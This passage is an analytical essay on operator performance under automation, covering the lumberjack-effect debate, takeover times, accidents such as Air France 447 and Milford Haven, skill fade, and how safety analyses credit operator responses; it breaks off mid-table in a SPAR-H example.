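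The lumberjack effect did not appear. Crews dealt with the stuck valve about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not change significantly. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the model had predicted it would fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the software stops or gives bad advice. Their best objection is that the relief valve broke but the procedure system went on working. If the inlet valve on the petrol tank sticks while the terminal's software is giving good advice, better software ought to make the operator's job easier.

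They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. This is correct, though a companion experiment in France partly fills the gap. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that automated procedures in the French experiment made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance during failures. But there were only about six participants, judging by the published statistics. Most were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

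Eight crews is also a small sample from which to conclude that an effect doesn't exist. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They had added comparable data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect, with p-values of 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance. They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%, so it would very probably have detected an effect of the size they assumed. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about sample size, but more data of the same kind can't address the objection that the aid never failed.

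The result on situation awareness is the weakest part of the study. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the experimenters compared the ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues say, knowing that a measurement matters is different from knowing its current value. A terminal operator can know that the tank level is important without knowing that it is 30 centimetres below the rim.

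The two sides also disagree about how much weight to give the operators' opinions. Crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, which fits the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed this evidence. These reports deserve some weight, because experienced operators may sense a problem that a study of eight crews is too small to detect. But opinions don't always match behavior, as when Skitka's students obeyed an aid they doubted, and the crews may just have disliked an unfamiliar system.

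So each side claims more than it has shown. The laboratory experiments support the trade-off for newcomers whose automation breaks down completely. The Halden experiment suggests that trained crews can handle a plant fault at least as well with a highly automated aid, as long as the aid still works. Neither set of results shows how a licensed crew copes when a highly automated procedure system carries out the wrong step, which is the case that matters most for safety.

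### Whether a real plant has a degree of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection is that nobody can say how automated a working control room is. A nuclear plant has interlocks, controllers, protection systems and automatic sequences, all active in different combinations. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they describe going back to a 1998 experiment in which experts had labelled six scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to reproduce the labels by counting the automatic devices, how long each was active and how often operators took over from them manually, but found that almost any labelling was possible, depending on the formula.

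Practitioners have had similar trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed series of levels and then dropped those policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in many combinations, and these don't fall into a single order from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the idea of levels useful, and nobody said yes.

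This is a good argument against assigning one number to a whole plant, but it applies less to a designer deciding how much a single aid should do. Jamieson and Skraaning, for example, could easily rank the four settings of the procedure system at Halden.

### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute over the stuck valve became a dispute over what "automation failure" means. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024), published with 15 commentaries, argues that confusion about the term has left researchers unsure which failures are suitable for testing predictions about operators.

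Skraaning and Jamieson sort the failures caused by automation into three groups. An elementary failure is the loss of one automatic function, as when the tank's level controller loses power. In a systemic failure, a bad sensor, a broken component or another automatic system keeps the automation from working properly, even though it may be doing exactly what its designers intended. An interaction breakdown comes from a poor match between the automation and its users, as when a mode of operation is hidden from them. Most experiments stage elementary failures. The stuck relief valve at Halden counts as a systemic failure, because the procedure system could not continue until the crew had dealt with the valve.

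The Boeing 737 MAX is the obvious case for a wider definition of automation failure. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, recount how faulty sensors triggered it in two fatal crashes. MCAS did what its designers had specified for the reading it received, so a definition limited to automation that departs from its specification would exclude one of the most important automation accidents on record.

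van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, take the operator's point of view and count any loss of the automation's support, or any erroneous behaviour, as a failure. By that standard, the Halden crews did face one. But a very wide definition makes the lumberjack effect hard to test, since it is unlikely that every kind of failure affects operators in the same way. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, also sees limits to the concept as the boundaries of the system expand. Mumaw would rather change the subject. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the specialist's main job is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed.

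The exchange did not settle whether the lumberjack effect holds in control rooms, but it showed which experiments are missing. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving for their commentary and found only two that had staged a systemic failure. There is also little evidence yet that operators respond differently to the three groups. The Halden researchers have started simulator studies of systemic failures, which should be more informative than further replies.

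### Showing what the automation is doing

According to a presentation from the US National Academies, lowering the degree of automation reduces the harm from failures but also the benefits. Another remedy it lists is transparency, which means that the display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. At the terminal, showing the inlet valve's position could expose the leak that the controller otherwise hides, without reducing the controller's authority.

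The best evidence from real operators is mixed on whether showing them what automation is doing improves their performance. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear simulators. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of controllers, interlocks and other automation attached to individual parts of the plant. In the third, where the automation executed whole procedures and had its own display, the benefit did not recur.

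It is unclear why it didn't. Perhaps showing a controller's actions adds a lot because they are normally invisible, whereas a crew already knows the procedure that the automation is working through. The result is inconvenient because newer control-room products are more like the automation in the third experiment.

Research on transparency outside nuclear power is more encouraging. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military and only one nuclear. They found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. Skraaning and colleagues found that tests of the most widely used transparency model gave inconsistent results, partly because researchers had turned the same model into quite different displays.

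More information can also overload operators and distract them from their main tasks, as transparent displays did in a 2009 Halden experiment cited by Skraaning and colleagues. They mention electronic stability control in cars as automation that works well unseen, since it corrects a skid before the driver could use an explanation. Boeing likewise left MCAS out of the flight manual and pilots' transition training because it assumed pilots would never have to deal with the system. Hiding automation is reasonable only if that assumption is true, and it was not true of MCAS, which could act on a single faulty sensor.

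### Changing the degree during operation

Another way to avoid the trade-off is adaptive automation, which changes the degree of automation with the situation or the operator's state. The system might take on more tasks when the operator is overloaded and hand some back when there is little to do. In principle, this gives operators help when they need it and enough work to stay alert.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes one such design, which responds to vigilance instead of workload. At the high setting, the software resolves short-term conflicts between aircraft by itself. When the controller's measured vigilance falls, the system drops to a low setting, highlights aircraft that could come into conflict within 60 seconds and leaves the controller to act. It also highlights any aircraft that has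 flown 1.5 nautical miles (12 seconds at 450 knots) since the controller last looked at it.

This design gives controllers more to do when they are least alert. That may be fine in quiet traffic, where the extra tasks wake them up, but it could be dangerous if a conflict is already developing. The right change can also be unclear when a controller is both tired and very busy, because low vigilance is a reason to add tasks and high workload is a reason to remove them. If the system changes its own authority, controllers also have to keep track of what it is currently handling, because someone who believes the software is still resolving conflicts will wait for it to do so.

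A fair test of adaptive automation would need to include failures soon after a switch and cases where the system misjudges the operator's state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined what adaptive automation implies for its guidance on validating control rooms, which usually involves testing a crew with a fixed division of work. At the terminal, it would be simpler for the operator to set the inlet valve by hand during a few quiet deliveries each week. This would preserve some practice without measuring brain activity.

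### Signallers and the interlocking behind them

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson had expert railway signallers run a realistic simulation at three levels of automation that signallers use at work. At the low level, they set every train's route themselves. At the medium level, the system sent trains along fixed paths, and the signaller stepped in for any train that needed a different one. At the high level, software called Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to choose routes and decide which train should go first.

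Perceived workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and when the experimenters disrupted the service. In the team's earlier interviews and observations, by contrast, automation had not reduced workload during disruption. Performance varied least between signallers at the high level of automation. Balfe and colleagues see a strong case for automation in these results, but think the medium level could bring much of the benefit at lower cost and complexity.

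This doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, for much the same reason as at Halden. Disruption on a railway means late trains or broken equipment, and route-setting software is partly designed to cope with those. The experiment shows that automation can help experts during disruption, as long as the automation itself is working. It did not measure situation awareness, because the team found no suitable validated tool.

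Signallers also have protection that many operators lack. At all three levels, a separate interlocking prevents both people and software from sending a second train into an occupied section of track. A poor decision by the route-setting software therefore normally delays trains by only minutes, and the signaller has time to work out what went wrong. The trip on the petrol tank provides the same kind of protection, so a terminal that keeps it independent can reasonably let software set the inlet valve. The pilots were the only protection against a failure of MCAS, and Boeing had left the system out of their manual.

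## Taking over: time, understanding and skill

When automation fails and no separate system keeps the plant safe, an operator has to take over. Most research on takeovers measures how fast people respond, usually in cars, probably because it is easy to time a driver taking hold of the steering wheel. Speed matters a lot on the road, but in aircraft and process plants the worse problem is often that the operator responds promptly without understanding what is wrong.

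### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has six steps: notice, look, understand, choose, act and stabilise. Suppose the inlet valve at the fuel terminal sticks open during a night delivery. The operator notices the high-level alarm, looks at the gauge and the pipeline's flow meter, and understands that petrol is still arriving although the controller has ordered the valve to close. The operator then chooses between stopping the pipeline and diverting the petrol to another tank, acts by phoning the pipeline company, and watches the level until it is steady.

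If nobody is loading and the level takes an hour to rise from the alarm point to the rim, an operator who needs 15 minutes for all this has 45 minutes to spare, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds to take over.

People taking over control may act before they understand the problem. Drivers often brake before they know what they are braking for, which is usually sensible. Airlines expect pilots to stabilise the aircraft before diagnosing the fault, because the aircraft keeps moving while they think.

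### Seconds on the road

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was defined as the interval between an alert or a visible hazard and the driver braking, steering or pressing a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels about 90 metres. But averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

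Much of this spread arises because drivers take longer when they are given more time. In the slowest condition, the car gave a 60-second countdown and drivers used about 20 seconds of it. The 2.72 seconds therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to, so designers shouldn't treat it as the time a driver needs.

Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative. The table gives the average change in takeover time.

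| Comparison | Change in seconds |
|---|---|
| Long instead of short time available | +1.35 |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 |
| Alert instead of no alert | −0.58 |
| Sound instead of a visual-only alert | −1.41 |

The last figure comes from five or fewer studies. The contrast between handheld and hands-free tasks suggests that much of the delay comes from freeing the hands. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not hold a device if they may have to take over urgently.

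Average takeover time is also the wrong statistic for safety. If a fleet of cars hands over control a million times a year, and one time in 1,000 the driver needs longer than the car allows, 1,000 takeovers will fail each year but the average will barely change. The published averages leave out drivers who never responded, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The averages also don't measure how well drivers took over. In some experiments, drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

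For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe amount of warning, though earlier reviews they cite gave figures. According to one, less than seven seconds is not enough for a fully distracted driver, while another put an adequate warning at ten seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car must recognise a problem about 330 metres ahead to give ten seconds' warning.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a smaller meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%. That is a far larger effect than in the larger analysis, where alerts took half a second off an average of 2.72 seconds. Traffic shortened takeover time in the smaller analysis but lengthened it in the larger one. Alerts clearly help, but I would not base a safety argument on either estimate of how much time they save. They also help only with failures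 that the automation detects.

Automation can fail without warning the operator. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator on a two-lane road where they had to overtake slower traffic. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as if it had not detected it. The drivers could steer but not brake.

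The experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering wheel. In one, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other, a small push gave the driver full control, and the automation gradually took it back once the driver had relaxed for a second. Drivers felt the car understood them less when its steering forces conflicted more with theirs, and they complained when it resisted them. This complicates the "act" step, because a driver who has understood the danger may still have to overpower the automation. With the second arrangement, a driver who swerves and then relaxes may also return control to software that still hasn't detected the motorcycle.

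George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. The drivers had been warned of failures and experienced one in every automated run, so we can learn little from the experiment about how drivers react to unexpected failures.

### Working knowledge

Unlike a driver, a control-room operator can't see most of what matters just by looking up. Bainbridge gives the example of operators of manually controlled plants, who would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing before taking over.

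In her account, operators used that time to build up the results of predictions and decisions that would be useful later, including what they themselves were going to do, rather than a set of readings. At the terminal, a manual operator would know that the tank will be full around four o'clock, that two road tankers are late, and that the inflow therefore needs to be reduced at about three. Someone who has only watched the automation may know just the level, and would have very little information to go on if they had to act at once.

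The figure of 15 to 30 minutes comes from observations of old plants, not from measurements of how long operators need, and a good display of recent trends might shorten the time. Where a safety analysis allows the operator a fixed number of minutes to respond, that time has to cover catching up on the state of the plant as well as acting.

Bainbridge thought manual shut-down was workable if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators might gain time with responses they had practised until they were automatic. If a failure called for more actions than one person could take in time, she advised automating some and leaving the rest to a highly practised operator.

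### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight to the second.

The aircraft was cruising at night at about 35,000 feet, with the captain resting outside the cockpit, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The co-pilot who was flying announced almost immediately that he had the controls, so judged on speed alone, the takeover was excellent.

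He also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply and slowed. The other co-pilot soon noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but neither pilot called for the procedure for this. The displays listed consequences of the problem, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message identified the problem itself. The other co-pilot read these messages out while the aircraft climbed.

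Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The left-hand speed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds and was working again before that warning began. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and nobody on board had identified the stall.

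The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he missed the critical first minute and a half or so before he returned. BEA considers that this made a diagnosis very difficult, because he would have had to question the co-pilots about what had happened and there was no time. His difficulty clearly illustrates what Bainbridge meant by working knowledge.

The instruments made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that trigger the stall warning, so the warning stopped in the middle of the stall. When the pilot did lower the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Guidance bars on the display also disappeared and reappeared, and at times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

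Poor handling played a part too. BEA describes the first control inputs as abrupt and excessive, and notes that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. But a crew that recognised the stall early could have corrected the handling. BEA cannot say why the pilot kept raising the nose, but lists several possibilities, including that he thought the aircraft was going too fast.

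At first the crew needed to do very little, because even in the degraded mode the aircraft would have stayed practically level without any nose-up or nose-down input. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to use the emergency manoeuvre for lost airspeed, and many had also doubted the stall warning. They seem to have avoided an accident because they kept the aircraft's attitude and thrust roughly unchanged.

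### Alarm floods

The Air France crew also had to think amid a lot of noise. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the long stall warning, and BEA thinks the crew may not have recognised the stall warning because of it.

Process plants can produce far more alarms than that. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them, usually because one disturbance pushes many measurements past their limits.

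On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. During the disturbance, a valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not designed for it, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons came out and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began.

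The two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the full investigation report published in 1997. They needed to know that liquid was flowing into a vessel but not out of it. Comparing the two flows would have revealed this, but the control panel's graphics did not give them an overview of the process.

Besides the alarms, HSE lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down as causes. Still, the operators had five hours and did not find the blockage. Giving people more time helps only if they can use it to work out what is going on.

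Bainbridge had warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators, and wanted software to analyse alarms for them. In plants that can stop safely, a simpler measure is to agree beforehand that operators will shut down any unit whose behaviour they can't explain. With such a rule, the operators at Milford Haven would not have had to diagnose the problem.

### How skills fade

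Even an operator who understands the fault may be out of practice at controlling the plant. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. She argues that when people stop using a manual skill, they first lose this sense of how much to adjust and when.

Suppose, for example, that the tank's level is a little low, road tankers are drawing 300 cubic metres an hour, and the operator raises the inflow to 400. The tank's surface is 1,000 square metres, so the level rises 10 centimetres an hour. A practised operator cuts the inflow back to 300 as the level reaches the target. An operator who does this half an hour late leaves the level 5 centimetres too high. If the operator then cuts the inflow to 200 to compensate and is half an hour late again, the level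 ends up 5 centimetres too low. This sort of overcorrection is harmless in a big tank but dangerous in an aircraft near its maximum altitude.

An out-of-practice operator also can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own control inputs. Operators tend to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, so they should be more skilled than average at that moment.

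The best test of this in aviation only partly supports Bainbridge. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they ever practised with the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the on-screen guidance all off.

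The pilots could still fly by hand. On arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 8% of occasions with the autopilot, 23% when flying by hand with guidance and 15% when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had the most trouble during the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flying conditions and two of 32 in the other.

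Thinking without the automation was harder. When the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently, nearly all could still tune the equipment, but they missed five of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. Their average misses were under 1,000 feet when they only had to fly by hand on arrival.

The experimenters also disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults, including a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong, much as happened on Air France 447. The pilots had more trouble recognising such faults than flying the aircraft. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared hand-eye skills to riding a bike but said that cognitive skills require people to stop and think.

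Attention may be part of the explanation. When the experimenters asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% when flying without any guidance. These thoughts were associated with performance on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, but a correlation among 16 people can't establish that.

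The study did not measure the same pilots before they got used to automation, so it showed that their skills were weak but not that those skills had declined. The co-pilot was also working with the experimenters and withheld advice that a real colleague would give. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The study does not rule this out, because all 16 pilots had learned to fly and navigate without the automation.

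In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before and some after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

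This falls short of proof that AI deskills experts, though it got a lot of attention as such. The two groups were different patients, nobody assigned the doctors to work with or without AI for this comparison, and other things in the clinics may have changed. It also matches control work poorly, because the doctors handled the instrument themselves throughout and never had to take over from a machine. I find it hard to believe that experienced endoscopists forget what a polyp looks like within three months. They may have got used to searching less thoroughly. If so, the nearest equivalent is an operator who stops scanning the trends because software does it, which is more a lapse of monitoring than of skill.

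### What practice can restore

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Where that was clearly impractical, she wanted them to practise on simulators. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a high-fidelity one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Pictures of the control panel are enough for learning to recognise faults from steady readings, but faults that appear as changes over time require a simulator that shows the readings changing.

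Air France 447 shows what simulator training can miss. A few months before the accident, the co-pilots had practised losing their airspeed readings, but the exercise included no warning messages and the real flight produced many. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude and when they knew it was coming. A pilot can pass such exercises without having to work out, while startled, what is happening.

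Unannounced and varied failures would be a better test, although an instructor can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

There is little direct evidence on how much practice helps. Drivers in Zhang's meta-analysis were about a second faster at their second takeover, but that was often in the same session as the first. Being able to anticipate an alert made drivers about half a second faster, so perhaps half the gain from repetition comes from expecting the alert, which a driver on an ordinary commute won't do.

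Casner's results suggest that operators should practise thinking ahead as well as handling the controls. Terminal operators who practise on the inlet valve during quiet deliveries, for example, could also estimate when the tank will be full before they look at the software's answer. If the tank has room for 2,000 cubic metres, and 400 flow in and 300 flow out each hour, it will be full in 20 hours. The sum is easy, but doing it keeps the operator thinking ahead, and comparing the result with the software's answer gives immediate feedback. Pilots are supposed to make a similar estimate when the flight computer calculates where to begin the descent.

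All of this costs money. Bainbridge's last irony was that plants that hardly ever need an operator may need to spend the most on training. Managers of such plants will be tempted to cut that spending.

### One person, many machines

Remote supervision makes working knowledge even harder to maintain, because a person who looks after many vehicles can't follow any of them closely. Driverless taxi companies mostly avoid this problem by leaving the driving to the vehicle. When the software's confidence is low, the vehicle slows or stops and sends a query to a remote worker, who answers without steering.

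This works as long as the questions come at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo later wrote that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

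Suppose, for example, that each car in a fleet of 500 needs a minute of remote help once every ten hours. Four remote workers can easily handle the resulting 50 minutes of work an hour. If a power cut makes all 500 cars request help at about the same time, the same four workers need 125 minutes to handle the requests, and the last car blocks a junction for two hours.

Hiring more staff for such a rare event is expensive. Waymo said it would give its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which removes many of the requests for help. That is probably right for dark traffic lights, but it also leaves more decisions to the vehicle in unusual conditions. Operators of other fleets should plan for the number of machines that could need help at once because of the same storm, software fault or network failure. The average number of requests per hour is nearly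 useless for estimating that peak.

### Operators who saved the system

Accident reports give a biased view of operators, because a fault that somebody corrects in time may produce only a brief incident report. The BEA complained that crews' reports of earlier airspeed failures were often too imprecise to analyse. Some rescues are well documented, though.

On 7 October 2008, less than eight months before the Air France crash, a Qantas A330 over the Indian Ocean twice pitched its nose down without a command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to false data from one of the aircraft's sensor computers, which the flight control computers failed to filter out. More than 100 people were injured. Because the automation itself had caused the dives, only the pilots could deal with them, and they recovered from both and landed at an airfield in Western Australia.

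On 15 January 2009, birds knocked out both engines of US Airways flight 1549 soon after take-off from New York. The crew landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. Their checklist was designed for a failure at high altitude and was far too long for the time they had. The captain started the auxiliary power unit early, which kept the flight computers powered and the aircraft's stall protection working during the glide. People who cite this flight as a victory of humans over automation tend to omit the role of that protection.

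Both crews flew in daylight and could see the horizon, so they could tell what the aircraft was doing even when the instruments or engines had failed. The Air France pilots were in the dark, in or near cloud, and had only displays they no longer trusted. I suspect this mattered at least as much as any difference in skill.

A rescue can also take days. When the tsunami of March 2011 struck the Fukushima Daini nuclear station, a few miles from Daiichi, three of its four reactors could no longer get rid of their heat. Daini still had one power line from outside, so its control rooms had working instruments. Staff inspected the damage on foot, worked out which pumps they could save, and laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to reconnect them. They changed the order of the work as the reactors' condition changed, and brought all four to a safe shutdown within four days. No procedure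 covered this, and the staff probably could not have managed it without instruments showing which reactor was in the most danger.

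## What safety analyses assume about the operator

Before a plant starts up, safety analysts have to estimate how often its operators will fail to stop an accident. A designer who relies heavily on the operator can leave out a second sensor or buy a cheaper automatic shutdown system, so an optimistic estimate can leave the plant with weaker automatic protection. Little evidence supports these estimates, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how wrong they can be.

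### Counting the safeguards

The usual method in the process industries is layer of protection analysis. An analyst picks one accident, such as an overflowing tank, and estimates the frequency of an event that could cause it. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the safeguard fails when it is needed.

According to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011), a safeguard counts in a safety analysis only if it is independent of the event that started the accident and of the other safeguards, and is fast and strong enough to stop the accident. The company must also maintain it and have evidence that it is as reliable as the analyst claims.

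A person who answers an alarm can meet these conditions, but human error is hard to measure at any one site, so some companies give people no credit. Process Improvement Institute (2026) defends giving credit on the grounds that instruments also fail and an operator can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. However, an operator who has dismissed many false alarms may also dismiss a true one.

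### The tank calculation

Suppose the petrol tank's level control fails once in ten years, the operator fails to deal with one alarm in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100. The table shows the expected number of overflows and how two changes affect it. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Control failures a year | Operator fails | Trip fails | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
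| Alarm has its own gauge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Alarm shares the controller's gauge | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Better controller, unpractised operator | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

A tank with a separate gauge overflows about once in 10,000 years, so a terminal with 20 such tanks would have an overflow about once every 500 years on average.

Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a sticking shared gauge causes all the control failures, the alarm stays silent each time, the operator gets no warning, and overflows are ten times as frequent as calculated. If a stuck valve caused half of the failures instead, the alarm would still work for those, and the overflow frequency would be 0.00055. Analysts rarely know the split, so it is safer to give the operator no credit.

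The better controller makes the tank ten times safer if operators respond as reliably as before. If they get so little practice that they now fail half the time, the tank is only twice as safe. If they never responded, the figure would return to 0.0001, the same as with the old controller. The 50% is invented, and the evidence on how much skill operators lose is mixed. Still, an analyst who changes the controller's number but not the operator's needs a reason to assume that operators will perform as well as before.

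The terminal would also have to justify the 0.01. In *Control systems*, the British regulator HSE accepts a failure rate no lower than one failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary controller, or about 0.09 a year. Anyone who relies on a lower rate to show that a plant is safe has to treat the controller as a safety system and provide the evidence that requires.

A gauge shared by the control room display and the alarms contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. On paper, the depot had a gauge, alarms, operators and an independent high-level switch. According to an analysis by JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the gauge's float stuck, which froze the level on the display and disabled the alarms. The gauge had stuck so often before that staff used alarm clocks to time deliveries. The high-level switch was in the wrong position, and staff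 did not properly understand how it worked. The tank overfilled, and the fire spread to 20 tanks.

HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* reports that the official investigation recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling. Companies then analysed their own tanks, often badly. The British guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* lists the errors that HSE found, including underestimating human error, counting the operators' contribution twice, and using failure data that experience at the site did not support. Some analysts also ignored common causes that disable several devices at once.

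The guidance also warns of a subtler mistake. An analyst may lower the expected number of deaths because people are seldom near the tank, even when the emergency plan would send an operator there to investigate an overflow.

### Credit for answering an alarm

HSE assumes that in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the correct action one time in 10. It accepts one in 100 at best, and only where a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. For comparison, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) handbook on the method uses one in 100 for a relief valve and one in 10 for an ordinary control system.

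A company that claims an alarm and its operator will together fail less than one time in 10 must treat them as a safety-related system. The alarm then needs a safety integrity level, a graded standard of reliability that engineers also apply to trips. The alarm must be independent of the process controller, look different from other alarms and stay in view while active. The operator's response must be written down, simple, obvious and always the same.

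Even a perfect operator depends on the alarm's hardware. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that the hardware alone contributes a failure probability of 0.045 with an ordinary control system, or 0.024 with equipment built to a safety integrity level. For an overall failure probability of one in 10 with the ordinary system, the operator can fail no more than about one time in 17. Neither system can achieve one in 100, even if the operator never fails.

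Time is the other constraint. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that estimates how quickly the plant needs a response, how long the operator takes to decide and how long the corrective action takes. The tool then shows whether a credit of one in 10 is realistic. It does not cover a second such credit, which would bring the figure to one in 100.

The one-in-10 figure is a convention rather than a measurement, and the true rate at a given terminal could be well above or below it. It is useful mainly because it limits how much an analyst can improve a plant's calculated safety by making optimistic assumptions about operators.

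### Estimating human error with SPAR-H

Nuclear analysts usually want more detail than a single round number provides. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst splits a task into diagnosis, with a basic error probability of 0.01, and action, with a basic error probability of 0.001. They then rate eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and the way the organisation works.

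Each rating has a multiplier. Boring and Blackman explain that most multipliers represent normal, degraded or severely degraded performance, but some represent better than normal performance. Low experience, for example, multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 10 and of an action error by 3.

When several factors are rated badly, multiplying the basic probability by their multipliers can give a result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If three or more factors are worse than normal, the analyst therefore calculates the error probability as N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1), where N is the basic probability and C is the product of the multipliers.

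The table applies SPAR-H to the high-level alarm at the terminal. In the first three rows, the operator has about as much time as the job normally takes.

| Analyst's ratings | Diagnosis error | Action error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
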